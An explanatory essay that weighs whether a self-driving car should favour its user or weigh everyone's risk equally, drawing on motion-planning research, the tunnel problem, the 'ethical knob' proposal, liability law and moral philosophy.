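# Should a self-driving car side with its user or weigh everyone equally?

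## What it means for a car to favour someone

In a self-driving car, or automated vehicle, software does the driving, at least under stated conditions. Almost every movement the car makes shifts risk from one person to another. If it leaves a cyclist a wide gap, it protects the cyclist but moves the people inside closer to oncoming traffic. Slowing down at every crossing protects pedestrians but delays the passenger. Whoever writes the software has to decide, deliberately or by default, how much weight to give the people inside relative to those outside.

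There are two opposed answers to this question. On the alter ego view, the car is the agent of its user, the person for whom it makes the trip, and should act on that person's priorities, including the wish to get home unhurt. On the impartial mediator view, the car should give equal weight to everyone its actions affect, whoever owns it or rides in it. Various compromises lie between the two. The disagreement is about the car's ethical bias, which means any systematic difference in the weight it gives to different people's interests. The term doesn't imply blame. Few people object, for example, to parents' ethical bias towards their own children.

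### How the software picks a manoeuvre

The bias takes effect in the motion planner, the software that plans the car's movement over the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an open-source planner that generates a set of trajectories, each a possible path with a speed at every point, and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user nearby. The planner then sorts the trajectories by validity, and considers one that exceeds the limit on acceptable risk only if no better one exists. It gives each remaining trajectory a single score, which rises as the trajectory gets worse. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest score for one time step, then the planner repeats the process.

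Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Geisslinger and colleagues put harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimate it from American crash records, using the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle that is hit. When A and B, with masses m_A and m_B, collide, the sudden change in A's velocity equals the closing speed multiplied by m_B / (m_A + m_B). If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 94% of the closing speed and the car's by about 6%. So if a planner counts only injuries to the car's own occupants, hitting the cyclist adds very little to the risk it calculates.

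Adding up probability times severity over all the possible outcomes gives a person's expected harm. The planner combines the cost of risk with two other costs, mobility (getting there quickly) and comfort (gentle acceleration and braking):

J_total = J_risk + J_mobility + J_comfort

A sum of this kind determines how much of one harm the car will accept to avoid another. If ten seconds of delay add as much to the total as some small increase in a pedestrian's risk, the car will accept that increase whenever it saves more than ten seconds. The sum also sets trade-offs between people. It multiplies each person's expected harm by a factor, and the size of that factor relative to the others is the person's weight. Leaving someone out of the sum gives them a weight of zero.

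Engineers can easily make that choice without noticing. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that most published planners either minimise risk as it looks from the car's own position or assume that risk is the same for both parties. The risk often differs. When a car cuts in from a lorry driver's blind spot, its sensors may show that the gap is safe, while the lorry driver has no idea that the car is coming. An engineer who programs such a car to "minimise risk" may unintentionally make it favour its own user.

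Other designs also involve weights. Some planners combine costs with strict rules, such as a minimum distance the car must always keep, and a strict rule amounts to a very large weight on whatever it protects. A system that learns from experience still needs a reward or cost signal, and as Roff (2018) observes in *The folly of trolleys*, engineers must choose the system's objectives and decide how it trades them off when they conflict. A system that learns by copying human drivers acquires the weights those drivers use.

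### The weight w

A simple formula is enough to show what is in dispute:

J = w × (expected harm to occupants) + (1 − w) × (expected harm to others)

The car chooses the manoeuvre with the smallest J. With w = 1, the choice is egoistic and gives no weight to harm to anyone outside the car. With w = 0.5 it is impartial, and with w = 0 it is altruistic and gives no weight to harm to the car's own occupants. The formula is only an illustration, and real planners have many more terms.

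Suppose a car with one occupant is coming up behind a cyclist. If it stays in its lane, the occupant has a 0.1% risk of death and the cyclist 0.5%. If it moves over towards the oncoming traffic, the occupant's risk rises to 0.4% and the cyclist's falls to 0.1%. (These figures are invented, and far higher than anyone would tolerate on a real road.) Counting death as the only harm, the impartial car compares

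staying: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30
moving over: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

and moves over. The altruist moves over too, and the egoist stays where it is. To find where the choice flips, set the two costs equal. Moving over saves the cyclist 0.4 points of risk and costs the occupant 0.3, so the costs balance when 0.4 × (1 − w) = 0.3 × w, which gives w = 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that value the car stays in its lane. At w = 4/7 the occupant counts for four-thirds as much as the cyclist, so a fairly modest preference for the passenger is enough to change what the car does.

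Tolksdorf and colleagues built three planners that correspond to these three values of w and ran them through 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. The egoistic planner minimises risk to the car, the altruistic planner minimises risk to other road users, and the collective planner minimises the average of the two. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car turned before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the other two waited. Across all scenarios, the collective car's own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than the egoistic car's, while the risk to each other road user was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. The altruistic car had the highest total risk, because it was in much more danger itself than the collective car and did not reliably make others much safer.

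These numbers are encouraging for impartiality, but they come from a simulation in which the other vehicles never reacted to the car. The researchers also had to assign by hand how uncertain each other road user was about the car's next move. And the planner does not account for how many people are in each vehicle. Its severity estimate depends on speeds and angles, so a full minibus weighs no more than a car with a lone driver.

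The same arithmetic applies to time. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models vehicles at a traffic bottleneck, each with a cost that combines its own delay with the extra delay its choice causes across the whole system. An angle θ sets the mix, from 0 for a purely selfish vehicle to π/2 for a fully altruistic one. A total for the whole system would ordinarily include the vehicle's own delay, so this "fully altruistic" vehicle is closer to w = 0.5 than to w = 0.

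### Ordinary traffic

The weights affect ordinary driving as well as crashes. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a patent granted to Google, describes a car that calculates a sideways distance to keep from each nearby object. The distance is larger for a big truck or a fast car than for a slow-moving car, and it is also large for cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians. Each distance then gets its own weight, which determines how far it shifts the car's path to one side. According to the cycling news site road.cc, Google's car did give cyclists extra room, at some theoretical risk to the people inside. Accepting that risk for the cyclists' benefit amounts to setting w below 1.

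Speed near a crossing raises the same issue. Himmelreich (2018), in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, notes that any car going faster than walking pace cannot avoid a child who runs out at the last second. Walking pace is too slow to be useful, so engineers must pick a speed that trades the child's safety against the passenger's time. As Himmelreich puts it, "Algorithms become policy," since software makes this trade the same way in every car that runs it, while a human driver makes it alone and differently each day.

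A car that gives weight to other drivers' interests can still merge assertively. The collective planner of Tolksdorf and colleagues accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when it estimated that the other drivers could predict its movements well. When it estimated that they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts on automated vehicles about an everyday conflict. A passenger will be on time for an important meeting only if the car keeps up its speed, but a cyclist ahead is travelling half as fast. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, though the opposite lane is empty for now. The passenger's punctuality, the cyclist's safety and comfort, and the traffic law all bear on the decision. The experts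 consistently ranked safety first and were flexible about following the rules strictly. Their answers are useful as a record of professional judgement, but they don't establish how much risk to the cyclist a passenger's lateness could justify.

One thing the single weight w cannot show is how a car treats the various people outside it. An example in Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, an account of research from Ingolstadt, has a car choosing its position between a lone cyclist on one side and a car with four occupants on the other. Driving closer to the cyclist lowers the risk to the four. A complete description of the car's bias would need a separate weight for each person:

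J = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where h is a person's expected harm and w that person's weight.

### The quarrel over dilemma cases

Much of the public discussion concerns dilemma cases, in which every available manoeuvre is likely to harm someone. Their model is the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can let it run into five workmen or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one.

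Himmelreich calls such extreme situations a distraction, because solving them does not tell an engineer how fast a car should approach a crossing. Roff objects that they misrepresent how a car makes choices. The person in a trolley case makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow, whereas a car makes a long series of choices from incomplete sensor data, each with only probable results. To teach a learning system to handle trolley cases, engineers would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of them, and they would already need to know the right answer.

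Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases are useful even if cars never face one. The ideal gas law assumes particles without size, which no real gas has, yet it describes real gases well enough to be useful. An idealised moral case can likewise isolate a feature that matters in messier real ones. Keeling also argues that trolley cases remain relevant when outcomes are uncertain. The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This requires some prior idea of what makes an outcome good or bad, which trolley cases help to supply.

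Keeling concedes that trolley cases are a poor basis for programming a car to respond to a crash, because programs based on them assume knowledge the car will not have, such as exactly how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. Himmelreich also objects that people disagree about morality, so society needs a compromise more than a correct answer. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the result, but argues that this is not enough, because a society could agree on an immoral rule.

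This dispute matters less to the question of whose side the car takes than its intensity suggests, because a dilemma and a narrow overtaking gap both require a value of w. Dilemmas make the conflict vivid and can test a principle, but everyday cases happen far more often and probably have more effect on how many people get hurt.

### What "the user's bias" can mean

When people say that a car should or should not share its user's bias, they may mean the user's preference for themselves over strangers, or the user's moral opinions about other people. Those opinions may be thoughtful, such as the view that children deserve extra protection, or plain prejudice. In the longer formula above, self-preference is a high weight on the user's own harm, while opinions and prejudices are unequal weights on other people's harm.

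Human drivers show the second kind of favouritism when they discriminate by race. Himmelreich cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting at a crossing as white ones, and that black pedestrians waited about a third longer. A car trained on those drivers' behaviour could reproduce the pattern even if it gave its own passenger no priority.

People's moral opinions can also contradict what they want for themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, reports six online studies in which participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred for themselves cars that protect their passengers at all costs. Someone building a faithful alter ego for one of these participants has to decide whether to copy the participant's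 moral opinion or their preference for their own car.

The alter ego view requires the car's priorities to come from the user, so it does not always produce a selfish car. An altruist's car would drive altruistically, and the car of someone who sincerely counts everyone equally would drive just like an impartial mediator.

### Who chooses, and what they choose

A car's ethics setting is the part of its software that fixes how the car trades harms to different people against one another. Who chooses this setting is a separate question from whether it favours anyone. Whoever chooses it could pick a setting that favours someone or one that favours no one.

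| | The setting favours the occupants | The setting counts everyone equally |
|---|---|---|
| **The user chooses** | A user sets w to 0.8 | A user sets w to 0.5 |
| **One rule covers all vehicles** | Uniform occupant priority: every car uses, say, w = 0.6 | Every car uses w = 0.5 |

The top row describes cars with an "ethical knob", a proposed dial that would let users set w. The driving modes that some manufacturers already offer give users a little of this control. Under uniform occupant priority, in the bottom-left cell, every car gives its own occupants the same extra weight and no user can change it, so the cars are partial even though they all follow the same rule. An argument against letting users choose is therefore not enough to show that cars should be impartial. Someone who worries that reckless people will turn the dial to 1 could accept either cell in the bottom row.

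In practice, a manufacturer may make the choice for its whole fleet. This case falls between the rows of the table, because a buyer can still choose by picking the brand.

### Impartial, utilitarian, unprejudiced

A car can be impartial without being utilitarian, that is, without minimising total harm, though writers on the subject often treat the two as the same. Suppose one manoeuvre gives the occupant no risk and the cyclist 0.5%, and another gives each of them 0.3%. A utilitarian car takes the first because the total risk is lower, while a car that aims to spread risk equally takes the second. Both are impartial, because neither would choose differently if the occupant's and the cyclist's risks were swapped. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues scores manoeuvres with separate terms for total risk, inequality and the greatest harm that anyone might suffer.

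A car can also depart from utilitarianism for reasons unrelated to how risk is spread. In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, the motorcyclist will die and the crowd will be unharmed. If only harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, because killing someone is morally different from allowing a death. A car built on that distinction doesn't favour anyone, since it would spare the motorcyclist whoever the motorcyclist was.

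A car can be unprejudiced without being impartial. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age and gender out of their harm estimates, and a manufacturer could do the same in a car with w = 0.9. That car would treat all strangers alike but strongly favour its own passenger over any of them.

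## The case for a car that acts as its user's alter ego

The best-known example in favour of the alter ego view is the tunnel problem. Millar (2015) uses it in *Technology as Moral Proxy* to ask who should decide what a car does. Steve is travelling in a self-driving car along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road and trips in front of the entrance. The car cannot brake in time, so it can either carry on and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Steve.

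Millar, a philosopher, thinks this dilemma has no objectively right answer, so engineers cannot settle it with their expertise. An engineer who programs every car to spare the child, or every car to spare the passenger, makes a contestable moral choice on other people's behalf. Millar thinks Steve should make the choice because his life is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not.

### The car as a moral proxy

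The argument rests on a comparison with medicine. When patients cannot speak for themselves, a relative often decides for them as their moral proxy. Millar extends the term to machines that make morally significant choices for somebody, starting with the implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Jane, a fictional patient whose story draws on first-person accounts, is at a work meeting when her defibrillator gives her several painful shocks and saves her life. While the device is on, it carries out a decision to resuscitate her. If Jane came to prefer not to be resuscitated, it would keep shocking her until someone else switched it off, because she cannot do that herself.

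According to Millar, an ideal proxy only conveys what the patient wants and makes no decisions of its own. Relatives find this hard. In one Canadian case, parents refused a routine operation for their severely disabled seven-year-old son because they thought it would prolong his suffering. The court had to consider whether they had separated their own interests from his, and it ruled against them. A machine has no grief or self-interest to set aside, and Millar suggests that a well-designed one might come closer to the ideal than a person.

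Until the later twentieth century, doctors commonly made medical decisions for their patients, and sometimes lied to them as a matter of principle. Medical ethicists now condemn this as paternalism and hold that doctors need their patients' informed consent. Millar thinks engineers risk repeating the doctors' mistake. Suppose Google's engineers program Steve's car to protect him whenever the car is not legally at fault, but Steve believes he ought to risk his life to save a child. The car then acts as Google's proxy and overrides him. Millar considers it paternalistic to exclude Steve from the decision even if the engineers choose the setting he would have chosen.

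A popular version of the argument, published in Quartz, compares the tunnel case to a cancer diagnosis. Doctors let the patient accept or refuse chemotherapy. By this argument, engineers should likewise let the driver decide what the car does in the tunnel case, since it is in effect an end-of-life decision. They would have to explain what the settings do and ask for an explicit choice, because a user who never noticed a default has not consented to it.

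Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin also defended user-chosen ethics in 2015, in *Autonomous Cars and their Moral Implications*. Thoma writes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that defenders of this position want personalisable settings so that users can bring the car's programming closer to their own moral views. Thoma adds that users who have this control should bear most of the responsibility for what the car does. That responsibility is a burden on the user, and it distinguishes an ethics setting from a comfort feature such as seat heating.

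### Software that learns its owner's values

Millar wants users to make explicit choices. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that most of them would. They cite studies of pension contributions, organ donation and consumer technology in which most people kept the default, even when the choice was simply to opt in or out. They propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers a person's moral preferences from thousands of records of that person's behavior and then instructs the car to follow them. If the owner buys recycled paper, gives to an environmental charity and never uses foam cups, the bot might set the car to switch off its engine at stops and use the air conditioning only on hot days. Etzioni and Etzioni see a simple forerunner in Nest's thermostat, which observes a household for a week and then heats the home to suit it.

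Etzioni and Etzioni divide a car's choices into those the law has settled and those it leaves to individuals, and the bot handles only the second kind, so a car will not speed past schools even if its owner habitually does. The law settles some choices only in part. It requires cars to yield to pedestrians, but a considerate driver keeps well clear of them while another goes as close as the law allows, and here the bot would copy its owner. The law would set a permitted range for the weight w, and the owner's character would determine its value within that range.

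The bot does not cover the tunnel problem. In rare emergencies that neither the law nor the bot covers, Etzioni and Etzioni would have the car choose at random whom to harm, and no-fault insurance would compensate the victim. Their car therefore acts as its owner's alter ego in everyday traffic but not in dilemmas, where Millar would give the user authority.

Behaviour is also an uncertain guide to values. Etzioni and Etzioni warn that a car that learned from millions of drivers would pick up common habits, such as tailgating, rather than ethical ones. A car that learned from a single driver would have a similar problem. Someone who regularly passes too close to cyclists may think this is wrong and do it anyway, and an ethics bot would have to work out whether the habit or the belief reflects the person's values. This problem rarely arises with a thermostat, because people who turn up the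 heating nearly always want to be warmer. Etzioni and Etzioni describe ethics bots as a research agenda, not something ready to install.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a direct control instead. Their knob has three basic settings:

- **Altruistic:** the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people.
- **Impartial:** every life counts the same and the car minimises deaths. If the numbers are equal, it follows a preset presumption or chooses at random.
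- **Egoistic:** the car always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. This setting could also be extended to the passenger's family.

The user can change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board, instead of choosing only once by buying a car with a fixed setting.

Three settings are enough only if the car knows for certain who will die. For realistic cases, Contissa and colleagues make the knob continuous. Its position corresponds to w in the formula given earlier, with death as the only harm. At w = 0.6 the passenger counts 1.5 times as much as a stranger. Suppose that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a third party:

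swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
going straight: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves despite its preference for the passenger. If the third party's risk is 70% instead, the figure for going straight falls to 0.28, so the car goes straight. An impartial car would still swerve, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is less than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. When more people are involved, the car multiplies each side's figure by the number of people on that side. With four passengers and two third parties, the first example becomes 1.20 for swerving and 0.72 for going straight, so the car goes straight.

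Near the egoistic end the consequences become extreme. If going straight is certain to kill one third party, the car swerves only when the risk to its single passenger is below (1 − w)/w:

| w | Passenger's life relative to a stranger's | Highest risk to the passenger at which the car still spares the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |
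| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% |

At w = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian with certainty to avoid a 10% risk to its passenger, and at w = 0.99 it would do so to avoid a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this, and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

The knob sets a single weight, so it does not settle how the car should share risk among strangers. Suppose the car can go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A utilitarian car goes straight, because that means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. An algorithm that Derek Leben modelled on John Rawls's theory of justice considers only the worst-off person under each option, so it swerves, because that person's chance of dying is then 60% instead of 90%. Contissa and colleagues find the decision to swerve counterintuitive.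 A person who did not know which of the four they would be has a 22.5% chance of dying if the car goes straight and 45% if it swerves. But a user who sided with Leben could not tell the car so by turning the knob, because it conveys the user's self-preference and leaves out most of the user's moral opinions.

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated egoistic, collective and altruistic planners, which come close to a working version of the three settings. In their simulations, though, the researchers rather than a passenger chose between the planners.

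### What the setting would mean for liability

The knob appeals to Contissa and colleagues largely for legal reasons. In three dilemma cases, they compare a human driver who did not create the danger, a car whose manufacturer preset its response, and a car with a knob.

| The choice | Human driver stays on course | Manufacturer programs the car to stay on course | Car with a knob |
|---|---|---|---|
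| Several pedestrians ahead, or one passer-by to the side | Defensible, because the driver does not actively cause a death | Doubtful | The setting is irrelevant and the car should minimise deaths |
| One pedestrian ahead, or the passenger | Defensible as necessity | Depends on the jurisdiction | Necessity may excuse an egoistic setting |
| Several pedestrians ahead, or the passenger | Defensible as necessity | Unjustifiable in any jurisdiction | Necessity may excuse an egoistic setting |

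Necessity is a defence for people who do harm to escape a danger. The details vary between countries, but usually the person must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not cause and cannot otherwise avoid, and the harm they do must be proportionate to it. A programmer faces no danger, and legal systems differ on whether someone who is not in danger may use the defence to justify saving one stranger by harming another. The knob leaves the decision to the passenger, whose own life is at stake. Contissa and colleagues conclude that necessity could then protect the passenger from punishment, as it protects a human driver. The passenger might still have to pay damages, and insurers would presumably charge more for a selfish setting.

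Users would not have every defence that drivers have. In the first case, a driver who stays on course can argue that letting people die is different from killing someone. A user who sets the car's response in advance chooses between staying and swerving on equal terms, and so cannot use that defence.

The necessity defence may also fit the knob less well than the table suggests. The danger arises just before the crash, but the user may have chosen the setting weeks earlier, when nobody was in danger. Contissa and colleagues consider it enough that the user anticipated such a situation, but a court might disagree. They also question whether the defence could apply when the passenger's risk was 2% and the other person's death was certain.

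### The argument in three premises

A legal defence shows at most that the user would escape punishment. The moral argument for the alter ego view needs three premises:

1. A person may give her own life extra weight when it conflicts with a stranger's.
2. An agent may do for its principal, the person it acts for, whatever the principal may do for herself.
3. A self-driving car is its user's agent.

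If all three are true, the car is permitted, but not required, to give its user's life extra weight, up to the amount the user could rightly give it herself. The argument covers only the user, so extending it to a friend in the back seat would need a further step.

Some philosophers support the first premise by denying that morality always requires impartiality. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discusses a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her only after reflecting that morality permits husbands to do this, he has had "one thought too many". Williams argues more broadly that people's reasons to go on living come from their projects and attachments, so it would be unreasonable to demand that they give these up whenever an impartial calculation required it.

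Samuel Scheffler gives the idea a more definite structure in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Scheffler's "agent-centred prerogative" allows people to multiply costs to themselves by some factor, M, before comparing them with costs to others. They may decline to do what is best overall if their own loss, once multiplied, outweighs the good they would have done. M corresponds directly to the knob's position:

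M = w / (1 − w)

Setting the knob to 0.6 therefore gives an M of 1.5. Scheffler gives no figure, but a finite M excludes the fully egoistic setting, under which no number of strangers could outweigh the passenger. On this reading, the philosophy of partiality supports a moderate preference for the user and rules out an absolute one.

### Refusing a sacrifice and redirecting harm

Even a moderate preference for one's own interests may permit too much, a problem Shelly Kagan raised in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984). If people may keep a sum of money rather than give it up to save a stranger, because they may count their own losses more heavily than a stranger's, the same weighting seems to let them kill a stranger to gain that sum. Most people accept keeping the money but are appalled by the killing, so a prerogative to refuse sacrifices needs a separate rule against doing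 harm.

Cars face the same problem. Suppose a lorry drifts into a car's lane, and the car can save its passenger only by mounting the pavement and hitting a pedestrian who was in no danger. A planner that minimises weighted risk treats this like any other trade-off, and mounts the pavement if the passenger's weight, w, is high enough. Yet hitting the pedestrian is much harder to defend than declining to drive into a wall. The tunnel problem lies somewhere between the two, because Steve is refusing to die for the child, but his own car is about to kill the child.

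A defender of the alter ego view can add a constraint, for instance that the car may never endanger someone who was safe in order to protect its user. Within that limit, the car would still favour its user when choosing a following distance or lane position. But Contissa and colleagues argue that choosing in advance erases the difference between staying on course and swerving, and the constraint depends on a closely related difference. Its defender would have to explain why a person can decide beforehand never to sacrifice herself without also deciding to harm whoever is in the way. That explanation is possible, since people make standing decisions of this kind in ordinary life (a swimmer may resolve never to enter rough water to rescue anyone), but a formula with a single weight cannot represent such a decision.

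### Panic and planning

The second premise assumes that whatever is permissible for the principal is permissible for the agent. Whether that is true depends on why people forgive a driver who saves herself. If she was justified, she did nothing wrong, and someone acting for her could do the same. If she was excused, she did something wrong under pressure that would have overwhelmed almost anyone, and her excuse does not cover an agent who was under no pressure.

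*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* observes that human drivers have very little control in a crash, whereas an automated vehicle may be able to determine how the harm is distributed. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, draws a moral distinction between a driver who hits pedestrians through a bad reflex and a programmer who deliberately puts them at greater risk. A user who sets the knob to egoistic ahead of time is more like the programmer.

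This defeats any version of the alter ego view that appeals to what drivers actually do in emergencies, but not the version based on Scheffler's prerogative. That prerogative justifies calm decisions as well as frantic ones. People exercise it whenever they buy themselves a safer car instead of giving the money to a hospital. But someone with time to think has less excuse for choosing an extreme setting, or for never asking who would bear the risk.

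### Whose agent is a mass-produced car?

A self-driving car is not obviously anyone's personal agent. A bodyguard or a lawyer takes instructions from one client, whereas a car company designs one system for many vehicles, and the person inside may be a taxi passenger who will leave in ten minutes.

Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an artificial agent acts for. It may act for "low-level" agents, such as the individual users who would otherwise have made the choice, or for "high-level" agents, such as manufacturers and regulators, who control many machines at once. The low-level answer suggests framing each choice as a single driver would see it. The high-level answer requires considering the combined effects of the whole fleet, which can lead to different decisions about risk. Thoma notes that much of the writing on dilemma cases assumes the low-level answer,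 because it moves directly from judgements about one driver's predicament to conclusions about how cars should behave.

Mass production does not in itself prevent a product from acting for its user. Defibrillators are mass-produced, and there is a strong case that Jane's should act for her alone. Thoma also allows that designers could build cars around their best estimate of what users value without giving users any control, and the designers would then keep most of the responsibility. The more important difference is that Steve's car affects other people, while Jane's defibrillator mainly affects her own body. This gives regulators a reason to treat the car partly as public infrastructure, even if Steve bought it and its software follows his wishes.

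Thoma sets out two arguments for the low-level answer, one of which is about responsibility. A "responsibility gap" arises when nobody answers for a machine's harms. If society can avoid this gap only by holding users responsible, then it seems unfair to impose choices on them that they did not control and that make sense only from the fleet's perspective. As Thoma points out, this assumes that only the user could bear responsibility, and many people dispute that. Manufacturers and their insurers are obvious candidates.

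The other argument is based on liberal neutrality, the principle that powerful institutions should not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. Institutions can respect this principle by letting people decide for themselves, as states do with religion. This works well when one person's decision doesn't intrude on what others may decide for themselves. But a knob set to 0.9 reduces the safety of pedestrians, who may disagree with that setting just as reasonably.

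### The charge of paternalism

Thoma replies to Millar that imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs to make. People don't call a speed limit paternalistic towards drivers when its purpose is to protect children at a crossing. Calling a mandatory ethics setting paternalistic therefore assumes that the setting was the user's to choose, which is what the two sides dispute.

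The medical comparison makes this assumption easy to miss. A patient who refuses chemotherapy bears the consequences, but the decision in the tunnel also affects the child in the road. Millar gives Steve authority because his life is at stake. By that standard the child has an equal claim, and a car has no practical way to consult them.

Millar's charge of paternalism is partly right. In his example, Steve wants to give up his life for the child, but the manufacturer's setting prevents him. If Steve is alone in the car, his sacrifice wrongs nobody, and stopping him for his own protection is paternalistic. The charge therefore applies to a rule that forbids users to set w below 0.5, but not to one that forbids them to set it above 0.5. Passengers complicate the case for allowing settings below 0.5, because a parent who chooses one with a child on board is volunteering the child's life too,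 and an informed adult can consent only for themselves.

This leaves an asymmetry that is missing from Millar's position. Respect for autonomy gives users a strong claim to accept more risk for other people's sake, but it cannot by itself justify shifting risk onto others. A user who wants extra protection must rely on the three-premise argument, which Scheffler's prerogative limits.

### Letting owners pick their victims

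In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, Lin raises a different objection to adjustable settings, that they invite discriminatory targeting. An owner who could rank strangers might tell the car to hit members of a despised group first. A human driver with the same prejudice seldom gets the chance to act on it in a crash, but software could follow the owner's premeditated instructions in every emergency.

How far the objection applies depends on which settings owners can choose. The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* takes several options from Lin. An owner could count everyone equally, put certain categories of people first, put the owner's own life above all, or minimise property damage and legal liability. Putting certain categories of people first is the dangerous option, and a regulator could remove it. Contissa and colleagues' knob does not include it. Renda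 (2018), in *Ethics, algorithms and self-driving cars*, cites a proposed German principle that a car must never distinguish between people by categories such as age or race.

Limiting the settings users can choose addresses the worry about bigotry, but it also makes the car a less faithful alter ego. A rule against weighting strangers by category would stop a racist from programming his prejudices into the car, but it would also prevent a grandmother from telling hers to take special care to spare children. Users could still have the car favor them, which is the part of their outlook that other road users have most reason to resent, but they couldn't choose settings that reflect many of their more generous convictions.

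Manufacturers would have their own reasons to limit the settings they offer. A company might argue that it is not liable for harm that results from a user's choice, but The Conversation acknowledges that people could still blame the company for offering that choice. Contissa and colleagues, citing Lin, hold that a manufacturer whose knob permits an illegal setting is liable along with the user who selects it.

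## The case for a car that weighs everyone equally

If regulators or manufacturers limit the settings an owner can choose, they need a standard for deciding which to allow. A simple standard, the impartial mediator view, is that a given amount of expected harm counts the same whoever suffers it. The case for it starts from the idea that people's lives have equal worth, so a passenger's death is no worse than a pedestrian's, even if the passenger paid for the car.

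Someone who accepts that everyone has equal worth can still think that people may put themselves first. But a passenger's reason for doing so is that her own life is at stake, and that is a reason only for her. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* describes a careful driver, Sherry, whose car goes out of control through no fault of her own. She can let it hit Peter, who is sunbathing in a park, or steer into a ravine at mortal risk to herself. Kauppinen leaves open whether Sherry may save herself. A stranger steering the car by remote control would not share her reason to put her life ahead of Peter's, and a programmer is in much the same position.

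Bystanders also never agreed to the owner's setting. A passenger who dislikes it can take the bus, but a cyclist cannot tell whether the car behind has w set to 0.5 or 0.9. Taken literally, though, this argument would require all traffic to stop, because pedestrians have not actually consented to the risks from impartial cars or human drivers either.

A more workable test is whether everyone affected could accept the rule. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds, roughly, that an act is permissible if it falls under a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A pedestrian can object to w = 0.8 because the car would impose up to four units of expected harm on her to spare its passenger one. The passenger has a weaker complaint about w = 0.5, because that setting protects her as much as anyone else. Engineers also have time, when they write the software, to find a justification that the pedestrian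 could accept.

In John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment that turns the same test into a choice, people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Someone who is equally likely to be inside the car or in front of it has no reason to favour either place, so she would have reason to reject w = 0.8. Someone who drives everywhere and never walks would benefit from that weighting, but behind the veil she does not know that about herself.

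### Three rules that treat people alike

"Equal weight" can mean several things. Suppose a car with one occupant is passing a cyclist when a van pulls out, and the car can make one of three manoeuvres. The table shows each person's risk of death, again with invented and unrealistically high figures.

| Manoeuvre | Occupant | Cyclist | Total | Higher of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold its line | 1% | 6% | 7 | 6 | 5 |
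| Ease over | 4% | 5% | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Swerve | 7% | 7% | 14 | 7 | 0 |

A car that minimises total expected harm holds its line. A car that does the best it can for the worst-off person eases over, because the highest risk anyone then faces is the cyclist's 5%, which is lower than the highest risk under either alternative. A car that equalises risk swerves. All three are impartial, but only the first corresponds to w = 0.5 in the simple formula.

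Swerving is worse for both people than easing over. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and it is the standard objection to pursuing equality alone. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives an extreme example in which a car guided only by equality would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them.

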